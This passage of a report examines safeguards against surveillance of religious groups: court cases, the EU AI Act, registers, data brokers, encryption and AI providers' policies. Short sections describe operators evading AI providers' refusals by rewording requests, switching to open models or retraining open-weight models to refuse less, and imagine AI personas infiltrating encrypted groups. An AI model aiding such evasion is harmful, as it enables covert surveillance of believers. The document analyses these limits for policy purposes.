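This reasoning suits AI surveillance better than a test based on fear does. Software can transcribe a mosque's streamed sermons without putting a stranger in the prayer hall, so it may frighten nobody, but using it on the mosque and not on the church next door is still unequal treatment. Worshippers could challenge the surveillance only if they found out about it, and the plaintiffs in *Hassan* had leaked documents to rely on.

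### State secrets

Even plaintiffs who have an informant's help can fail to get a trial. Yassir Fazaga, a California imam, and two other Muslims sued the FBI in 2011 with the help of Craig Monteilh, who had spied on their mosques. The government claimed the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure could endanger national security, and in 2012 a judge dismissed the claims of religious discrimination.

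An appeals court revived those claims in 2019. It held that the law on intelligence wiretaps required the judge to examine the secret evidence in private instead of dismissing the case. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022) the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading of the law but did not decide whether the privilege justified ending the case. In December 2024 the appeals court ruled that the trial judge had dismissed the claims too early and sent them back.

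The state secrets privilege has a real purpose, since an open trial could reveal to a suspect what the FBI knows about him. But more than fifteen years after Fazaga sued, no court has decided whether the FBI chose its targets by religion, and a ruling this late would do little to restrain the agents who ran the operation.

### The 2026 injunction

The churches that sued over immigration raids in 2025 had an advantage over most people the state watches, because the government had announced its plans. For more than thirty years, it had largely kept immigration agents away from places of worship. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security told agents to use their discretion and "a healthy dose of common sense" instead.

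Several Lutheran, Baptist, Quaker and other church bodies challenged the new policy in Massachusetts. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Stay*, Judge Saylor (2026) had "little difficulty" concluding that the policy broke the Religious Freedom Restoration Act. Under this 1993 law, the government may substantially burden religious practice only if it has a compelling reason and uses the least restrictive means. Saylor accepted that enforcing immigration law is a compelling reason, but found that a policy that set almost no limits on low-level officers was not the least restrictive means.

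The churches wanted the previous policy back. Judge Saylor refused because that policy, though perhaps sensible, contained almost no firm rules, and nobody could have told whether agents were obeying it. The *Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2026), which he signed on 13 February, is much more exact.

| Where | What the order allows without a warrant |
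|---|---|
| Inside a listed church or on its grounds | No immigration enforcement, unless there is an immediate threat to life or safety |
| Within 100 feet of an entrance | Enforcement only if there is such a threat or headquarters has approved the specific action |
| On the way to or from the church | No checkpoints knowingly set up to question people, unless there is such a threat |

The warrant exception is large because it includes warrants that immigration officials issue themselves. Saylor could not remove it, since Congress has barred judges like him from blocking arrests under such warrants. The order also does not cover the three Quaker bodies that had joined the lawsuit, after Saylor found that only some plaintiffs had shown standing.

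To get protection, the churches had to give the Department of Homeland Security the names and addresses of their places of worship. The list covers 5,320 churches (The Washington Times, 2026). The court refused to keep the list secret but warned the government against retaliation (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *New England Synod v. Department of Homeland Security*). Such a list protects churches only as long as the government obeys the court.

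The order may do little to limit immigration enforcement. Jessica Vaughan of the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours less immigration, told The Washington Times that immigration agents mostly work in jails or on planned operations against fugitives, and are not looking for people on their way to church. If she is right, the department's earlier policy of staying away from churches also limited enforcement very little.

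Other courts have mostly sided with religious groups. In August an appeals court upheld a similar injunction for Quaker, Sikh and Baptist congregations, citing sworn statements about changes to their worship, according to JURIST's *US appeals court affirms injunction blocking immigration enforcement at houses of worship* (2026). In Washington, a trial judge had ruled that 27 Christian and Jewish organisations probably lacked standing to sue. An appeals panel reversed that decision on 20 October, with one of its three judges dissenting (Pan, 2026, *Mennonite Church USA v. United States Department of Homeland Security*). The majority found a "credible threat" of enforcement, according to Law360's *Split DC Circ. Revives Faith Groups' Challenge To ICE Raids*.

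### The contempt motion

University Baptist Church in Minneapolis was on every list the churches gave the department, starting on 27 February, according to Law&Crime. Signs around the building told agents that a federal court order protected it. An undercover agent went in anyway on 28 May to record a martial arts class.

After the visit came to light in August, eleven faith groups asked Saylor to hold the government in contempt, as Word&Way's *11 Faith Groups Accuse Trump Administration of Violating Court Order* reports. He ordered the government to explain itself, according to MPR News' *Judge orders federal government to justify spying at University Baptist Church* (2026).

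The two sides disagree about what counts as immigration enforcement. The order covers any action, including an investigation, that agents take "in whole or in part" to enforce immigration law. The government says its aim is to protect federal officers, which it treats as a matter of ordinary criminal law. It also says that covering every event in a church building would turn churches into sanctuaries. The churches' lawyer, Kevin Friedl, called the government's argument "sophistry" because the agents were investigating people suspected of obstructing immigration enforcement, according to MPR News.

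The government has a reasonable point about the wording, since assaulting an officer is not an immigration offence. The way it reached its decision is harder to defend because, like the New York police, it judged its own compliance. A Homeland Security agent said in a sworn filing that he knew about the injunction and authorised the operation after deciding that it did not apply. Kaylor reports that the department has resisted handing over any documents from the time that would confirm this. The department could have asked Saylor in private before sending anyone in.

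The exact distances in the order proved useful because a judge can check compliance by measuring, which would not be possible with a rule about common sense. Agents had also watched the church from a library car park, which the churches say is within 100 feet of an entrance. The department replied that its agents "could not confirm" the distance.

Saylor gave no date for a decision at a hearing on 4 September, and he appears not to have ruled on contempt by late November. The churches also want documents about other protected sites and new procedures to prevent a repeat, according to Word&Way's *'A Weaponized Bureaucracy That Chills First Amendment Activity'*. The Massachusetts case has meanwhile reached an appeals court, where several Muslim groups have filed a brief supporting the churches. In the trial court, the churches have asked for a permanent injunction that would cover more denominations,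 according to Washington Lawyers' Committee's *Lawyers for 7,000 Religious Congregations Ask a Federal Court to Permanently End*.

The injunction did not keep the agent out of University Baptist, but news of it led the government to release its records of watching the building from outside, according to Kaylor. Other churches in the surveillance reports had no such order to enforce, and three were still asking for their records in November.

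Court orders also protect people less when an agency is used to breaking them. In January 2026, Minnesota's chief federal judge, Patrick Schiltz, found that immigration officials had violated 96 orders in 74 cases brought by immigrants, according to Bloomberg Government's *ICE Blasted by Minneapolis Judge for Violating 96 Orders* (2026). He thought the true number was almost certainly far higher.

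### Europe's ban on inferring religion

The European Union has tried to ban one kind of religious surveillance before it becomes common. Its AI Act prohibits systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, to infer their religion, race, political opinions or sexual orientation. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and fines became possible that August. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether to fine its public authorities.

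The Act makes an exception for sorting lawfully acquired biometric data, including in police work. A broad reading of this exception could allow much of what the ban forbids. The Act's preamble suggests a narrower reading, giving the example of sorting pictures by hair or eye colour.

The larger gap is that the Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for national security. The intelligence services most likely to watch a mosque would normally cite national security as their reason. A service with both police and intelligence duties could be hard to classify.

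The ban also covers only what software infers from a person's body. If a camera recognises a man entering a mosque every Friday, an officer can still work out his religion from the address. Most of the data used to flag people in Xinjiang came from phones, travel, electricity meters and home visits, which the ban would not have covered. Another part of the Act comes closer to addressing this by forbidding the use of only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. EU data protection law lets police process data about religious beliefs only when strictly necessary.

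Police may use live face recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack, and they normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first.

The Act also imposes duties such as testing and record-keeping for many other police systems, which it classes as high-risk. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2027. The delay left the ban on inferring religion in force. There seems to have been no major public case under that ban yet, so its strength has to be judged largely from its wording.

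### Suspicion, inspection and disclosure

| Rule | Does it require individual suspicion? | Who checks from outside? | How do outsiders learn of a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handschu, 1985 | Yes, specific information about a crime | One civilian on a panel of three | Complaints and lawsuits |
| Handschu, 2003 | Yes for investigations, no for visits to public places | Nobody regularly until the inspector general | Leaks, lawsuits and the 2016 audit |
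| Handschu, 2017 | Yes for investigations | A civilian on the police committee | The civilian's reports to the judge |
| 2026 injunction | No, it protects places | A judge, after a complaint | Documents from a criminal case |
| EU ban on inferring religion | No, it forbids the inference itself | National regulators, except on national security | Complaints and regulators' inquiries |

The 2003 rules are the clearest failure, because they allowed surveillance without suspicion in public places and left the police to check everything else. But requiring suspicion would not have been enough, because the audit found that police had met that threshold even in the cases where they ignored their deadlines. The surveillance of University Baptist suggests that firm rules on places would not have been enough either, because agents who decide in secret whether a rule applies to them can usually find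 a reason why it doesn't.

Disclosure seems to be the weakest part of American law on this subject. Nobody can rely on a leak or a prosecution to reveal an operation. Police have a fair reason to delay disclosure, since telling a suspect about an investigation would ruin it, but not to withhold it permanently. Under the federal law on criminal wiretaps, the people named in an order must normally receive notice within 90 days after the tap ends, although a judge can postpone it. No comparable federal rule covers a congregation that an undercover agent has visited. If software makes it easy to watch thousands of congregations, very few of them will ever learn of it through a criminal case.

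### Where courts are not independent

All these safeguards depend on judges who can rule against the government and officials who obey those rulings. China's constitution protects "normal religious activities", but the state decides what is normal. Officials in Xinjiang sent people to the camps without a court hearing. In Mali, the law required court orders, but a consultant still had a warrant check removed.

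An international court can document abuses and sometimes win compensation for the victims, but it has no police to enforce its rulings. Turkish judges convicted Yüksel Yalçınkaya again after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour.

In 2017 Russia's Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses as extremists, which turned ordinary worship into evidence of a crime. In June 2022 the European Court of Human Rights ruled the ban unlawful and told Russia to free the Witnesses it had imprisoned. The Council of Europe, which the court belongs to, had expelled Russia that March over the invasion of Ukraine. Four days after the ruling, Vladimir Putin signed a law under which Russia would ignore any judgment that took effect after 15 March, and Russian courts went on sending Witnesses to prison.

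## Data, technology and AI providers as safeguards

Even a government that ignores its courts is limited to the information and tools it has. It can't look up a believer's faith in a register that never recorded it, or read an encrypted message without the key. How much these obstacles protect believers depends on how easily the government can get round them.

### The Dutch population register

Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities kept a card on each resident for ordinary administration, listing name, address, family and religion. After Germany invaded in May 1940, Jacobus Lentz, the civil servant in charge of the registers, worked willingly with the occupiers and designed an identity card that was very hard to forge.

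In January 1941 the Germans ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. The existing cards did not record grandparents, so the order relied on people to report themselves. Nearly all of them did. Refusing was dangerous, partly because officials could check the cards. About 140,000 of those who registered counted as Jews under the Nazi definition. According to the German education website Lernen aus der Geschichte, officials marked their forms and stamped their identity cards with a "J". The stamp let any policeman identify a Jew in the street. Amsterdam's statistics office drew a map with one dot for every ten Jews.

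| Country | Jews living there | Share killed |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | about 140,000 | 73% |
| Belgium | about 66,000 | 40% |
| France | about 320,000 | 25% |

William Seltzer and Margo Anderson, who studied governments' misuse of population data, treated the Dutch population register as part of the explanation for the high death rate among Jews in the Netherlands during the Holocaust in *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001). Registration was much less systematic in Belgium, where a smaller share of Jews were killed, which fits their view.

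Other historians put more weight on who was in charge. J. C. H. Blom pointed out in 1989 that a German civilian government with strong SS influence ran the Netherlands, while the army ran Belgium. He also thought the Dutch were unusually inclined to obey their authorities. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller, who compared the Netherlands, Belgium and France, stressed that German police in the Netherlands could keep the deportation trains running without a long break. In France the Germans needed the French police, who became less cooperative. EHRI's *General Introduction Part II* describes how the Germans drew the civil service into anti-Jewish measures in all three countries, so willing officials alone can't explain the difference.

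Survival rates also varied widely between Dutch towns and provinces, although they all kept the same kind of register. The register probably made escape harder everywhere, but it can't explain the local differences, and nobody has separated its effects from those of other factors.

France's experience suggests that missing data is not enough to protect a religious group. The French census had not asked about religion since 1872, but in October 1940 the police registered nearly 150,000 Jews in the Paris region in about three weeks, again mostly because people obeyed an order to report. In July 1942 police went out with more than 27,000 names from that card index and arrested about 13,000 people. Many of the others had heard about the raid and hidden.

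Registers proved very difficult to destroy once compiled. In March 1943 members of the Dutch resistance set fire to Amsterdam's registry but burned only about 15% of the cards, and the Germans executed twelve people for the attack. In April 1944 British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that held the central copies of the identity records, killing about sixty people. By then the Germans had deported most of the country's Jews.

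### Countries that do not ask

Neither the US nor the French census asks about religion, and a 1976 US law says that nobody can be forced to answer such a question. Germany records church membership because it collects a tax for the churches, and England and Wales have had a voluntary census question since 2001. Asking has benefits, since without that question nobody could reliably show how British Muslims fare in housing or employment.

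A government can publish such totals without keeping a list of names, but even totals can guide surveillance. In 2002 and 2003 the US Census Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security counts of people of Arab ancestry, some of them broken down by postal code. The information was public and the bureau broke no law. The counts would have been a useful starting point for a police force like New York's, which was mapping "ancestries of interest".

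### Buying what the census does not ask

Governments can now buy much of the personal information that a census leaves out. In November 2020, the journalist Joseph Cox reported in *Motherboard* that Muslim Pro, a prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, was sending its users' locations to X-Mode, a data broker that sold location data to contractors and, through them, to the US military. Muslim Pro denied selling data directly to the military and cut its ties with X-Mode.

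Nobody has shown that the military used the app's data to pick out Muslims. US Special Operations Command, which had bought a different location tool, said it used that tool for missions overseas. But a list of phones running a prayer app is nearly a list of believers, and a phone that is at the same address every night is easy to connect with a name.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has acted against several data brokers. It alleged that Gravy Analytics had drawn virtual boundaries around places and sold lists of people who attended events connected with places of worship. Mobilewalla allegedly helped clients target Hispanic churchgoers, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. Under the FTC's final order, Mobilewalla may not sell location data from religious organisations. It may keep data from the automatic auctions that decide which advert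 a phone shows only to take part in those auctions, which can send a phone's location to many bidders, including those that lose.

These orders bind only the companies they name. The FTC's (2025) final order against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel also has an exception for some national security and law enforcement purposes, so it protects worshippers better from advertisers than from the police. Privacy International found similar exemptions in Britain, where the government exempts intelligence agencies from many of its rules even when it regulates AI.

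Congress could close the gap with a law like the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain records that they would otherwise need a court order to demand. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The Biden administration opposed the bill, arguing that foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same data. That is true, but a foreign government can't arrest an American in the United States for attending a mosque. POGO, a watchdog group, asks for a similar law in its petition *Tell Congress*. EFF, a digital rights group, criticizes Congress for still not adopting such safeguards in its September 2026 article *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*.

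Some congregations collect the data themselves. *How much privacy should you expect at church?* (Pidcock, 2026) describes Lakepointe Church in Texas, where unnamed insiders told a YouTube channel that one campus had more than 400 AI tracking cameras. A former worship pastor said that some were hidden. Josh Howerton, the pastor, replied that people could not complain both that churches were unsafe and that they had extensive security. He has a point, because gunmen have attacked American churches, synagogues and mosques, and cameras can help protect children. But an agent who wanted to know who came to a meeting at such a church could ask the church for the footage, or get a court to order it, instead of noting licence plates in the car park.

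### What encryption protects

End-to-end encryption makes a message readable only on the phones of the sender and the recipients. The company that carries it has no key, so it can't hand over the text even under a court order. A state that could once have copied a whole city's messages from one company's computers must now get into phones one at a time, which makes surveillance labour-intensive again.

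Even when messages are encrypted, the company that carries them may still know who wrote to whom and when, which can be enough to work out who belongs to a prayer group. Police who seize an unlocked phone can read what is on it, as they did at checkpoints in Xinjiang. Using an encrypted app can itself attract suspicion, as it did for ByLock users in Turkey.

Encryption also offers no protection against an informant in the group, because the software delivers a readable copy of each message to every member. If one person in a hundred would report to the police and each member joined independently, a group of 50 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one informant, and a group of 200 about an 87% chance. Small groups whose members know each other are much safer, but a congregation can't use them to organise a festival.

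AI might make such infiltration cheaper. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that build up a history online and then join encrypted groups. No one has documented such an operation. Ball argues that all the necessary technology exists, but the published tests cover only short conversations. A group that admits only people a member has met in person would also keep such personas out.

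A government can also restrict encryption. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest protection for stored data to new users in Britain, after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access. China blocks WhatsApp and Signal, which leaves most people with apps whose messages the authorities can read.

### What AI companies can refuse

AI companies try to stop surveillance by forbidding it in their usage policies, training models to refuse, running software that looks for misuse, and closing accounts. Anthropic admits that these measures are uneven, and they seem to work best early. Axios reported that in June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial platform for spying on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The platform was not yet running.

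An AI provider's ban has less effect on a customer that can use other models. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that some operators had moved to open models when the company's safeguards caused them too much trouble. Mali's platform was already running on other models.

Refusals can protect people even when they fail to stop an operation, because an operator who has to reword requests or change models loses time. But when an operator leaves, the company whose model it used loses evidence of the operation. The public knows about the Chinese religious affairs desk only because its staff used a company's model and the company examined how they used it.

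### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024 and later used a version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for them allowed foreign intelligence analysis but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the ban was only contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Defense Department used the model. Software in Claude Gov gave requests a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

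In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage, or use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

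The government argued that elected leaders, not a technology company, should control military operations. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The argument about control is serious because voters can replace a president but not the head of Anthropic, and officers need to know that their software will work in the middle of an operation.

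Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, accepted that the department makes military decisions but objected that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, made the same point in Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). ACLU and CDT (2026) also asked to brief the appeals court on how much data the department collects and the dangers of applying AI to it. If they are right about the law, the Pentagon could keep its promise to obey it and still do what Anthropic feared, for example by buying a list of everyone who visits a mosque.

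Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the next day. It allowed "all lawful purposes" but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics pointed out that the ban did not cover public information, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026). On 2 March OpenAI published extra wording that forbids deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the models run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safeguards, so that OpenAI can check for violations itself. If it works as described, this arrangement is stronger than Anthropic's contract, which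 gave Anthropic no way to see what the department did.

The wording of the ban on "deliberate" and "intentional" surveillance is still open to interpretation. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense*, Tech Policy Press asks what the ban means for Americans whose data the government collects incidentally.

Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. It rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that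 the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do national security work. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as still open in November. Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Congress was also considering a ban on using the label against American companies that decline contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

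Even if Anthropic won completely, it would not control what the Pentagon does, because Lin accepted that the department may choose any supplier. EFF supported Anthropic in court but argues that people's privacy should not depend on contract talks between a company and the military. The promises also cover only Americans. Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work, so its rule would not protect a Muslim in Jakarta whose prayer app sold his location.

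### The three-month gap

A company can't refuse requests made to an open-weight model that other people run themselves. Anyone who has downloaded such a model can keep it indefinitely and retrain it to refuse less. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly three months behind the best publicly available closed ones.

For surveillance, the delay is shorter than three months. According to Axios, none of the surveillance operations in Anthropic's September report used the company's most powerful models. Summarising sermons and sorting messages are routine tasks that a security service can do with a year-old model. Developers can try to keep knowledge of weapons out of a model, but they can't remove its ability to translate or summarise without making it useless to everybody else.

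Running a large model still takes expensive chips and people who know how to maintain it, which may slow down a poor country's police. Open models also have legitimate uses, such as letting a human rights group translate testimony on its own computer instead of sending it to a company that might have to give it to the police.

### Export controls

Governments have tried for decades to keep surveillance equipment away from repressive states. After the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, the United States barred exports of crime control equipment to China. American companies still helped build China's surveillance system, partly because such bans do not cover ordinary business technology like databases and servers, which makes up much of what police need.

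In October 2019 the US government restricted exports to 28 Chinese organisations, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, over abuses in Xinjiang. The restrictions made some American parts harder to get, but they did not stop either company from selling cameras around the world. Since 2021 EU exporters have needed a licence even for surveillance products that are not on the EU's export control list if they know that a buyer intends to use them for repression. Exporters can often avoid finding out by asking buyers few questions.

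Controls have worked better against specialised spyware. German prosecutors investigated FinFisher over software that had reached Turkey without a licence, and the company became insolvent in 2022. Few firms could make such a product, and its purpose was obvious. AI weakens this advantage too, since the consultant in Mali could use it to write much of a surveillance system instead of importing one.

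### Which safeguards are hardest to remove

The table lists the safeguards from the hardest to remove to the easiest.

| Safeguard | Limit it restores | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Not recording religion | Staffing, because officials must find believers themselves | A later government, through a new registration or by buying data |
| End-to-end encryption | Staffing and source, because police need phones or informants | A government that bans it, a company that drops it, or one member of the group |
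| Limits on selling data | Staffing | Regulators, lawmakers, or a broker the rules do not cover |
| Export controls | Staffing and analysis, mainly in poorer states | The exporting government, or a seller in another country |
| AI companies' rules | Analysis | The company, or a customer who changes models |

This ranking of safeguards is a judgment, and it changes with the country. In China, the first two safeguards barely exist because the state can read most messages and ask about religion at the door. In the United States, the census protects a churchgoer less than it used to, because data from his phone may reveal the religion that the census form doesn't ask about. A law against government purchases of such data would restore much of that protection, and limits on selling data would then rank higher.

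AI companies' rules rank last because they take the fewest people to remove. A security service can get round a usage policy by downloading a model, which is easier than damaging a register with explosives, as the Dutch resistance did. None of the five safeguards restores the enforcement limit. They can make believers harder to find, but once the police have a name, that person's protection depends on whether anyone will refuse to make the arrest.
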